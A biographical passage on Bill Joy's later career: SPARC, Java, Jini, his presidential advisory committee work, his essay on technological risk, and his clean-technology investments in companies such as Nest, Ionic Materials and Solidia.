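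Sun began using NFS in September 1984, released it in 1985 and published the protocols so that competitors could adopt them. At a trade conference in February 1986, machines from sixteen vendors shared files over one network. David Kashtan, whose benchmarks had reflected poorly on Berkeley Unix, wrote the server for Digital's VMS. Joy's C shell caused the NFS group some trouble because it deleted its temporary files while still using them. The server kept no record of open files and would have discarded the data, so the workstation had to rename such files and delete them later.

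Joy's claim to Solaris is weaker. Sun's first operating system, SunOS, was based on 4.2BSD. In 1987 Sun and AT&T agreed to merge Berkeley's features with AT&T's System V, and Sun built Solaris 2 on the result in 1992. Fearing that the agreement would shut them out, Digital, Hewlett-Packard and others started a rival Unix project. Joy thought this split had helped Microsoft. Solaris contained many of Joy's ideas, but most dated from Berkeley or from the NFS design. By 1992 he was in Colorado working on a different system.

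### SPARC

Sun's early computers all used Motorola processors. The original 68000 could not reliably resume an instruction after a page fault, so it was unsuitable for Berkeley's virtual memory. Motorola fixed that in the 68010, but Joy and his colleagues came to believe its processors would not keep up with improvements in chip manufacturing. Sun's scientific customers also wanted faster floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractions. Joy and his colleagues visited Motorola to ask for faster processors but did not get them, so Sun decided to design its own.

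They chose a method called RISC, which David Patterson had been developing at Berkeley since 1980. Joy had known about the project but stayed out of it because chip design tools were so tedious compared with software tools. IBM and Stanford had similar projects.

A 68000 program can add a number in memory to one already in the processor with a single instruction. A RISC program needs one instruction to load the number into a register, a storage slot inside the processor, and another to add it. But every SPARC instruction is 32 bits long and most do one small job, and this regularity lets the processor start a new instruction on almost every clock tick while it finishes earlier ones. The compiler builds complicated operations out of these simple instructions.

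SPARC also took "register windows" from the Berkeley chips. A procedure can use 32 registers at a time: 8 shared by the whole program, 8 for the values it receives, 8 for its own work and 8 for values it will pass on. When it calls another procedure, the window shifts so that the caller's last 8 become the new procedure's incoming 8, and the values don't have to go through memory. Joy had probably already run into slow procedure calls in his TCP code for the VAX. The drawback of register windows is that a long chain of nested calls uses them up, and the processor must then stop to save some of them in memory.

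Fujitsu manufactured the first SPARC chip, which ran at 16.6 megahertz and reached about 10 million instructions per second (MIPS), on a scale where the VAX-11/780 rates 1. Motorola's 68020 reached nearly 5 MIPS at almost the same clock speed. Sun began delivering SPARC computers in 1987, and their success persuaded many of the remaining doubters that RISC would sell.

Joy was one of several designers of SPARC. The 1988 paper that presented it to other engineers has a dozen authors, including Joy and Patterson, with Robert Garner listed first. Joy described his own work as refining the pipeline, which overlaps instructions, and improving floating-point performance. He also worked on several later SPARC chips. It is fair to call him a co-designer, provided that Patterson's group gets credit for the underlying ideas.

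### Joy's rule of computer speed

In 1983 Joy proposed a rule for the peak speed of computers, in millions of instructions a second:

S = 2^(year − 1984)

Joy's rule for peak computer speed gives 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) for 1984 and doubles the figure every year, reaching 1,024 MIPS for 1994 and 524,288 for 2003. Joy must have meant microprocessors, since a Cray-1 supercomputer had reached 160 MIPS in the 1970s.

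| Year | Joy's rule (MIPS) | A fast processor of the time (MIPS) | Rule divided by reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 8 | First SPARC, 10 | 0.8 |
| 1994 | 1,024 | 100 MHz Pentium, 188 | 5 |
| 2003 | 524,288 | 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 Extreme Edition, 9,726 | 54 |

Sun's own chip was slightly faster than the rule predicted in 1987, but actual speeds soon fell behind. The ratings depend on the test program. *CPU Performance*, a January 1994 article, gives Digital's 200-megahertz Alpha a rating of only 111, which would make the rule wrong by a factor of nine. Peak speed also overstates performance in practice, and the National Research Council preferred results from standard benchmark programs in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). But the rule's figure for 2003 is far too high by any measure. To reach it, a 3.2-gigahertz processor would have had to complete 164 instructions per clock cycle,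 and real ones completed about three.

Joy's estimate of the doubling time was too short. Under his rule, speed would have doubled every year, or sixteen times from 1987 to 2003. It actually rose from 10 MIPS to 9,726 MIPS, just under ten doublings, or one every 19 months. The seven-month difference is hardly noticeable after two or three years, but it compounds over longer periods.

Joy noticed the shortfall himself. In a November 1995 speech that Elon University includes in its collection of predictions, he said graphics hardware was improving a thousandfold every ten years, the "two-times-per-year curve that I wanted all along". David Hough, introducing notes on a 1991 talk by Joy, recalled that Eric Schmidt, another Berkeley graduate who worked at Sun, had said Joy was almost always right about the direction and sometimes wrong about the time scale.

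### Java

Java began as software for consumer electronics, which James Gosling and a few colleagues at Sun started working on in 1991. In 1992 they had a handheld prototype with a touch screen, a wireless connection and an animated interface, and it could serve as a television remote control. Joy later compared it to an oversized iPhone. Its large batteries made it bulky. Joy expected the memory it used to become cheap enough for small devices within a few years.

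Consumer devices contained many kinds of processor, and a program compiled for one would not run on another. Gosling's language avoids the problem by compiling programs for a machine that does not physically exist. The line `total = price + tax`, with whole numbers, becomes four instructions in a compact form called bytecode:

```
iload_1     fetch price
iload_2     fetch tax
iadd        add them
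istore_3    store the result as total
```

Each device has a program called a virtual machine, which runs bytecode instructions on the device's processor. Only the virtual machine has to be rewritten for a new processor. It can also check the instructions before running them, which became important once people were downloading programs from strangers' web pages. Sun announced Java in 1995, mainly as a language for the web.

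Joy cared most about safety. He had spent years on software that must never crash, and he told the museum that the hardest bugs were those whose effects showed up far from their cause. The C language makes such bugs easy to write. If a C program has a list of 10 items and stores something in the 13th place, it may silently overwrite unrelated data, and the system may fail minutes later in another part of the code. Java checks the position and reports the error at the faulty line. It also frees memory automatically, so a program can't keep using memory that now holds something else. These checks take time, which is one reason programmers still write most kernels in C. Joy complained in 2011 that California had earthquake codes for buildings but software had no equivalent.

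Gosling designed Java and wrote its first implementation. Joy backed the project, moved his research group's resources to it, and wrote *The Java Language Specification* (1996) with Gosling and Guy Steele. The book defines what every program must do, down to details that C leaves to each compiler. For example, a Java `int` always has 32 bits, and Java evaluates an expression's parts from left to right. Joy wanted a program to give the same answer on any hardware.

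Java did best on business servers. In browsers it lost to Flash, and Java ME, a version for phones that Joy's group had promoted from the mid-1990s, never attracted many users. Phones had 8-bit processors when Joy started talking about running portable applications on them. In 1999 he guessed that Java might be finished by 2010, and in 2011 he said that Android, Google's phone system, was what he and his colleagues had envisioned.

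Android fulfilled much of the plan, because programmers wrote applications in Java and the same application ran on many manufacturers' phones. But Google used its own virtual machine and did not license Java from Sun. Oracle, which had bought Sun by then, sued Google in 2010 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2021. Joy was right about how people would use phones, but Sun earned little from it. He also regretted that Sun had never built a small, clean operating system around Java, which he jokingly called "Jinux".

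### Jini and JXTA

Sun launched Jini in January 1999 to let devices on a network find and use one another without an administrator. Joy was its best-known advocate. Jim Waldo led the design, and the team included Ken Arnold, who had turned vi's screen code into curses at Berkeley. Suppose that someone plugs a Jini printer into an office network:

1. **Discovery.** The printer broadcasts a message asking for a lookup service, a directory that runs on some computer in the office. The lookup service answers.
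2. **Registration.** The printer gives the lookup service a proxy, a small Java program that knows how to operate that model. It receives a lease, say for five minutes.
3. **Use.** A laptop asks the lookup service for something that can print, downloads the proxy and tells it to print a document. The proxy sends the printer whatever codes it needs, so the laptop's owner has no driver to install.
4. **Expiry.** The printer renews its lease every few minutes. If someone unplugs it, the renewals stop, and within five minutes the lookup service removes it from the directory.

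The lease was a good way to handle broken or unplugged devices, which cannot report that they have left the network. But Jini's requirements were too demanding for manufacturers. Every device needed a Java virtual machine, or a nearby computer to run one for it, at a time when makers of cheap printers kept memory to a minimum. The industry also had to agree on common Java interfaces for each kind of device, because even with a downloaded proxy, the laptop's software had to be written in advance for the commands a "printer" would accept. Microsoft was promoting Universal Plug and Play, which did not require Java, and Apple later offered a simpler scheme that many printers used.

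Some businesses used Jini to link programs on their servers, where memory was plentiful and one organisation controlled both ends of the connection. Sun later gave the code to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintained it as Apache River until the foundation retired the project in 2022. In 2001 Joy also helped to launch JXTA, a set of protocols for computers to find each other and share data without a central server, but few people adopted it.

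### Aspen, departure and the sale to Oracle

Joy had moved to Aspen, Colorado, around 1990 to work in a smaller place with a small research group. There he tried to design a system simpler than Unix that would treat the network as more important than local files. He said in 2011 that he had attempted this kind of reinvention several times without success. He was also based in Aspen when he advised the White House and wrote his essay for *Wired*.

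Sun announced on 9 September 2003 that Joy was leaving. He told the museum he left because he had done everything he wanted to do at Sun, his group and the company had drifted apart, and he had become more interested in energy and sustainability. He had also disagreed with McNealy about how to respond to the slump that began in 2000. Joy thought it would be severe and wanted larger layoffs. He believed Sun had too many projects and underfunded most of them.

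He was right about the slump. Sun's annual revenue fell from about $18 billion in 2001 to about $11 billion in 2003, as internet companies failed and the survivors bought cheaper servers with Intel-compatible processors and Linux. Deeper cuts might have saved Sun, but they might also have driven away the engineers it needed to recover.

In *What Sun got wrong*, Bryan Cantrill (2026), an engineer who stayed until 2010, instead blames Sun for having become "bored with the mechanics of running a business". His example is a fast-growing start-up that already ran Sun's free OpenSolaris software in 2005 and wanted to buy Sun hardware. The start-up struggled to get anyone at Sun to answer the phone, and the person who finally did tried to sell it the wrong product. It then filled in a form on Dell's website in the middle of the night. A Dell salesman rang the next morning, and the servers were in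 place in less than two weeks.

One lost customer cannot explain the decline of a company that size, and Cantrill heard the start-up's side at length because he later worked there. But Joy made a similar criticism, saying that Sun's marketing had never been nearly as strong as its technology. Joy also pointed out that nearly every other workstation company had lost its independence, so Sun's habits can be only part of the explanation.

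In April 2009, Oracle agreed to buy Sun for $7.4 billion, and it completed the purchase in January 2010. Joy thought Java had led to the sale, because companies used it so widely to write programs for databases, which were Oracle's main business. Oracle still develops Java, but it laid off most of its SPARC designers in 2017.

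## Federal adviser and clean-technology investor, 1997 onwards

Joy began advising the government while still at Sun. The White House (1997) announced on 21 February that President Clinton would appoint him co-chairman of a new advisory committee on computing research and the future of the internet. *Executive Order 13092* (Clinton, 1998) added five seats to the committee and renamed it the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, or PITAC.

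The other co-chairman was Ken Kennedy of Rice University, an expert on compilers for parallel computers. Several of the 26 members had earlier connections to Joy's work. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn had designed TCP/IP, Susan Graham had worked on Berkeley Pascal, and Raj Reddy's group had set the target that Sun's first workstations were designed to meet.

Joy co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) for two and a half years. The White House's *President Clinton Names Raj Reddy and Irving Wladawsky-Berger as Co-Chairs* (1999) dates the change of co-chairs to 18 August. Joy stayed on as an ordinary member, and PITAC listed him as one three weeks later. He had left by 9 February 2001, when the committee sent a letter without his name (PITAC, 2001).

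### The case for long-term research

The main work of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee under Joy and Kennedy was *Information Technology Research*, a report that went to Clinton on 24 February 1999. It argued that the United States was spending too little on computing research, and too much of that money on short-term problems. After inflation, federal support in most critical areas had been flat or falling for nearly a decade. Over roughly the same period, makers of computers, chips, software and communications equipment had produced a third of the country's economic growth.

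Most of the money came from agencies with other jobs to do, such as defence. The committee thought it was sensible for these agencies, when they ran short, to choose projects that would soon help with those jobs. But if every agency did this, nobody paid for ideas that might take fifteen years to become useful.

Companies were unlikely to fill the gap. The industry spent about $30 billion a year on research and development, but more than 90 percent went to product development and most of the rest to near-term applied research. That left less than $1.5 billion for longer-term research, about as much as the whole federal computing research budget. Joy and the twelve other members from industry signed a statement saying that the private sector could not take over the government's role.

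PITAC asked for these increases, in millions of dollars:

| Area | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 112 | 268 | 376 | 472 | 540 |
| Networks and other shared infrastructure | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
| Research on the fastest computers | 180 | 205 | 240 | 270 | 300 |
| Buying the fastest computers | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Social and economic effects | 30 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
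| Total | 472 | 733 | 976 | 1,192 | 1,370 |

Each figure is an increase over the 1999 budget, so the five years total $4.7 billion. The fastest computers accounted for more than half of the first year's increase, but by 2004 software would have had the largest share, at 39 percent. PITAC warned that the country had become "dangerously dependent" on large software programs that often failed in unexpected ways. Joy had been making the same complaint for years, and committee members Graham and Kennedy shared it.

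One of the committee's goals was for computers to sustain a petaflop, a thousand trillion calculations a second, on real scientific problems by 2010. The Jaguar supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did so in 2008.

*Bill Joy, Sun Microsystems, Inc., Discusses PITAC Report* (Smith, 1999), an interview from November 1998, is the clearest record of Joy's own views. He said the committee's task for 1999 was to win over both parties in Congress. He argued that research creates new industries, whose taxes would help to cover Social Security when the baby-boomers retired. He also described spending on research as an investment in education, saying that Sun and Microsoft did their own research but industry was "still a net consumer" of people with doctorates.

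Joy distrusted the usual peer review of grant proposals because reviewers often fail to recognise the best ideas. PITAC proposed "Expeditions" as an alternative. Each would be a centre where a group imagined the future of computing, built a working version and learned from using it. Joy's model was Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, whose Bravo editor had given him ideas for vi. A single grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) was too small for an Expedition, but DARPA had already invited proposals.

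Joy's own career was good evidence for the argument, since DARPA had paid for Berkeley Unix and Sun had built a business on it. He also had an interest in the outcome, because Sun hired computer science graduates and sold machines to universities. The Computing Research Association's *Service Award Winners* (1999) honoured Joy and Kennedy for their work on PITAC, but the association represents the departments that stood to receive much of the money.

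### What Congress provided

Clinton requested $366 million in new money in his fiscal 2000 budget, about three-quarters of what PITAC wanted. Congress provided $235 million, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2000), or almost exactly half of PITAC's figure. According to the Computing Research Association, the NSF got $126 million, only $20 million less than it had requested, while DARPA got less than half of its request and Congress refused all $70 million for a scientific simulation programme at the Energy Department.

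Daukantas (2000) reports in *IT research is underfunded, president's board says* that members were nonetheless gratified. The next request was much larger. Bajcsy (2000) told the committee in *Information Technology R&D Crosscut for the President's FY2001 Budget* that Clinton wanted a further $594 million. Added to the first year's increase, that would have put spending about $100 million ahead of PITAC's schedule, although the totals may not be strictly comparable because the administration had merged two programmes.

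Spending did not keep growing at that rate. PITAC wanted it to rise from $1.4 billion a year to about $2.7 billion by fiscal 2004. The Congressional Research Service (2004) puts that year's budget at $2.2 billion, with a cut to $2.0 billion proposed for the next. The government delivered roughly 60 percent of the increase PITAC wanted, before allowing for inflation. Clinton's first request was explicitly a response to the committee, so PITAC can take credit for at least part of the rise, though some of it might have happened anyway during a technology boom.

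### "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because they mainly require knowledge rather than rare materials and large factories, and their products might copy themselves. A news story reposted by IATP, an agricultural policy institute, quotes his warning that accidents and abuses were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He wanted scientists to relinquish some research, with a system of verification to catch cheats. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark but doubted that verification would work. That doubt was reasonable, because the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system and talks on creating one collapsed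 in 2001. Joy had started thinking about the subject after a conversation in a bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who favoured narrower restrictions. Joy told the Computer History Museum in 2011 that he had worked out the story during a project on global poverty at the Aspen Institute. He said people had discussed such dangers widely in the 1950s, but "the conversation had gone cold". He took the idea to the editor of *Wired*, who helped him write the essay.

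The essay appeared little more than a year after the PITAC report, in which Joy had asked the government to pay for more high-risk research. The two positions are compatible, since the report dealt with computing and the essay mostly with how scientists in other fields might use it. But they posed very different political problems, because PITAC offered money to agencies and universities that wanted it, while relinquishment would have required every country to stop work that its own scientists and companies valued.

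By 2011 Joy had given up on policy work. He said that policy was "something I'm not very good at and is also depressing", and that he could contribute more readily to solutions. He was probably thinking of the essay, since PITAC got half of what it asked for in its first year, a better result than his remark suggests. Climate change also seemed more urgent to him now. He worried about feedbacks such as thawing tundra, which releases methane and causes further warming.

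### Choosing companies at Kleiner Perkins

In 1999, while still at Sun, Joy founded the investment firm HighBAR Ventures with two Sun colleagues, Andy Bechtolsheim and Roy Thiele-Sardiña, according to Edge's biography of him. Towards the end of his time at Sun, he was studying whether molecules, living cells or quantum effects could replace silicon chips, which took him into physics and chemistry. He also became friends with Amory Lovins of the Rocky Mountain Institute, a research group that promotes energy efficiency.

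Kleiner Perkins made Joy a partner in January 2005. InternetNews' *Bill Joy Returns to 'Sea Level'* says he had started work there about two weeks before the announcement. John Doerr, the firm's best-known partner, had sat on Sun's board, and Joy described working with him as a lifelong dream.

One of the firm's first projects after he arrived dealt with dangers similar to those he had feared in his essay. In February 2006, when governments were worried about bird flu, Kleiner announced a $200 million fund for companies working on defences against pandemics and biological attack. Schwartz credits Joy with helping to start it. The fund could support early work on vaccines, drugs and tests, but it was too small to prepare a country for a pandemic, since developing a single new drug can cost several times as much.

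Most of Joy's work was in energy. The Berggruen Institute lists wind, solar panels, energy storage and efficient chips among his fields. He told the museum in 2011 that he looked for scientific advances so large that they "seem nonsense when you first look at them", then for a team that could turn the advance into a product. The product also had to be cheaper than what people already used, such as coal or grid power. Joy did not want to rely on customers paying extra to be green, and he thought a cheaper technology would spread by itself.

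The firm looked at thousands of proposals a year and chose a few. By 2011 it had backed 50 or 60 sustainability companies, and Joy hoped that some would be "the Netscapes, Amazons, and Googles" of the field. This is ordinary venture capital reasoning, because a fund that puts $10 million into each of 50 companies would double its money if one returned $1 billion, even if the other 49 returned nothing.

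### Gains and losses

Kleiner's clean-technology investments included some of each:

| Company | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nest | Learning thermostats | Google bought it for $3.2 billion in 2014 |
| Silver Spring Networks | Networks for electricity meters | Went public in 2013; Itron bought it for about $830 million in 2018 |
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | Went public in 2018 |
| Amyris | Fuels and chemicals from yeast | Went public in 2010; bankrupt in 2023 |
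| Miasolé | Thin-film solar panels | Sold for a reported $30 million after raising more than $400 million |
| Fisker Automotive | Plug-in hybrid cars | Bankrupt in 2013 |
| Aquion Energy | Saltwater batteries | Bankrupt in 2017 |

Kleiner earned less than the sale prices because it owned only part of each company. Nest was still a clear success, reportedly returning about twenty times Kleiner's investment. Its product was also the closest to the computer industry, since it needed good software and a small device rather than a new kind of factory.

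Doerr said in 2021 that about $1 billion of green investments had grown to about $3 billion. If the average investment lasted twelve years, that is a return of nearly 10 percent a year. The rest of the field did worse. Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean technology between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half. But ordinary American shares returned at least as much over twelve years, and investors in venture funds expect a higher return for the risk and the long wait.

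Critics of the strategy say venture capital suits software much better than energy. A software company can find out cheaply whether customers want its product and then copy it at almost no cost. A solar or battery company may need hundreds of millions of dollars for a factory before it knows whether its product will sell, and it then competes on price with a commodity. Venture funds usually run for about ten years, which can be too short for such a company.

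Joy's test of being cheaper than the incumbent was sensible, but the incumbents kept getting cheaper. Conventional silicon solar panels cost about $4 a watt in 2008 and less than $1 by the end of 2012, mainly because Chinese factories expanded so fast. A thin-film company's target of $2 a watt would have been about half the price of silicon in 2008 but more than double it by the end of 2012. The price of American natural gas also fell by about two-thirds over those years, which made every alternative source of electricity harder to sell.

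The defence of the investment strategy is that somebody had to fund the early attempts, and a few of them mattered. Bloom struggled for years, then became much more valuable in 2025, when data centres needed power faster than the grid could supply it. Its rise supports Joy's view that such companies could become large, but it is a weaker defence of the strategy, because a fund gains from a late rise only if it still holds the shares.

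Joy's share of this record is hard to determine. The Rocky Mountain Institute, now called RMI, says he made more than 20 early-stage clean-technology investments at Kleiner, which would be more than a third of the firm's total in 2011. Other partners were responsible for some of the best-known deals. Doerr sat on Bloom's board, Ray Lane was Fisker's chairman, and Randy Komisar worked with Nest. Kleiner has not published returns for each partner, so Nest's profit and Fisker's loss are weak evidence of Joy's judgement.

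### Ionic Materials

According to Berkeley Engineering's profile, Joy left Kleiner in 2014 and is now chief scientist at the investment firm Water Street Capital. After leaving Kleiner, he personally led financing rounds for Ionic Materials and Solidia Technologies. These investments are better evidence of his own preferences than the Kleiner portfolio.

Ionic Materials, founded by Mike Zimmerman in Massachusetts, makes a plastic for use inside batteries. When a lithium-ion battery discharges, lithium ions travel from one electrode to the other through an electrolyte, usually a lithium salt dissolved in a flammable liquid. The liquid soaks a thin porous sheet between the electrodes. If the battery is damaged or badly charged, the electrodes can touch and the liquid can catch fire. Ionic's solid polymer replaces both the liquid and the sheet.

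Engineers have known about such polymers since the 1970s, but the older ones conduct ions well only when warm. The resistance of a sheet is its thickness divided by its conductivity. For a sheet 25 micrometres thick, at a fairly brisk current of 3 milliamps per square centimetre, the difference looks like this:

| Electrolyte at room temperature | Conductivity (siemens per cm) | Resistance of 1 cm² | Voltage lost |
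|---|---|---|---|
| Older polymer | 0.00001 | 250 ohms | 0.75 V |
| Ionic's polymer, as the company reported it | 0.001 | 2.5 ohms | 0.0075 V |

A lithium-ion cell supplies about 3.7 volts, so the older polymer would waste a fifth of that voltage as heat, and Ionic's almost none. The company also hoped its plastic would allow electrodes of pure lithium metal, which hold about ten times as much charge per gram as the usual graphite. With a liquid electrolyte, lithium metal tends to grow needles that cross the gap between the electrodes and short-circuit the cell.

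In 2017 Ionic showed that the same polymer could allow alkaline batteries, the cheap kind used in torches, to be recharged up to 400 times. This was perhaps the more radical idea, because zinc and manganese cost much less than the metals in lithium-ion cells. In February 2018 the company raised $65 million from investors including the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance.

Besides conducting well, the polymer must stay in contact with electrodes that swell and shrink, last for a thousand or more charges in a car, and be cheap to make by the square kilometre. Solid-state batteries of every kind have taken longer than their developers expected, and by the mid-2020s no carmaker had put Ionic's polymer into a mass-produced car. Meanwhile, ordinary lithium-ion batteries became far cheaper, much as silicon solar panels had.

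### Solidia

Solidia, which Kleiner had also backed, makes a cement that releases less carbon dioxide in the kiln and then absorbs some as it hardens. Ordinary Portland cement is made by heating limestone (calcium carbonate), which releases carbon dioxide and leaves lime that combines with silica. Portland cement is about 65 percent lime, so the limestone alone releases about 510 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and burning fuel brings the total to around 800.

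Solidia uses less limestone and a cooler kiln, at about 1,200°C instead of 1,450°C. Its main ingredient is calcium silicate, which is 48 percent lime. Builders harden Portland cement with water, but Solidia's reacts with carbon dioxide:

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

The reaction turns the cement back into calcium carbonate and silica, which bind the sand and stones together. By weight, a tonne of pure calcium silicate can absorb 379 kilograms of carbon dioxide, exactly as much as its limestone gave off in the kiln. Only the fuel's emissions would then remain. Real blocks do not react completely, and Solidia's own figures are a little lower:

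| Kilograms of CO₂ per tonne of cement | Portland | Solidia |
|---|---|---|
| Released in manufacture | 810 | 565 |
| Absorbed during hardening | Almost none | Up to 300 |
| Net | 810 | 265 |

That is a reduction of about two-thirds. The figure omits the energy needed to capture the carbon dioxide and deliver it to the concrete factory, and it slightly overstates Solidia's advantage because Portland concrete also absorbs some carbon dioxide from the air over several decades. Solidia's blocks harden in about a day, whereas ordinary concrete takes about 28 days to reach its rated strength.

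Solidia's concrete has to harden in a chamber filled with carbon dioxide, so it suits paving stones and blocks but not concrete poured at a building site, which is a much larger market. It is also less alkaline than ordinary concrete and protects steel reinforcing bars less from rust. A New Jersey company, EP Henry, began making paving stones commercially with Solidia's cement in 2019, and Solidia raised a further $78 million in 2021. Its output has remained tiny compared with the roughly four billion tonnes of cement the world uses each year. Solidia designed its cement for existing kilns, which avoided one common obstacle, but each concrete manufacturer still had to install sealed chambers and find a supply of carbon dioxide, in a business where a paving stone sells for a dollar or two.
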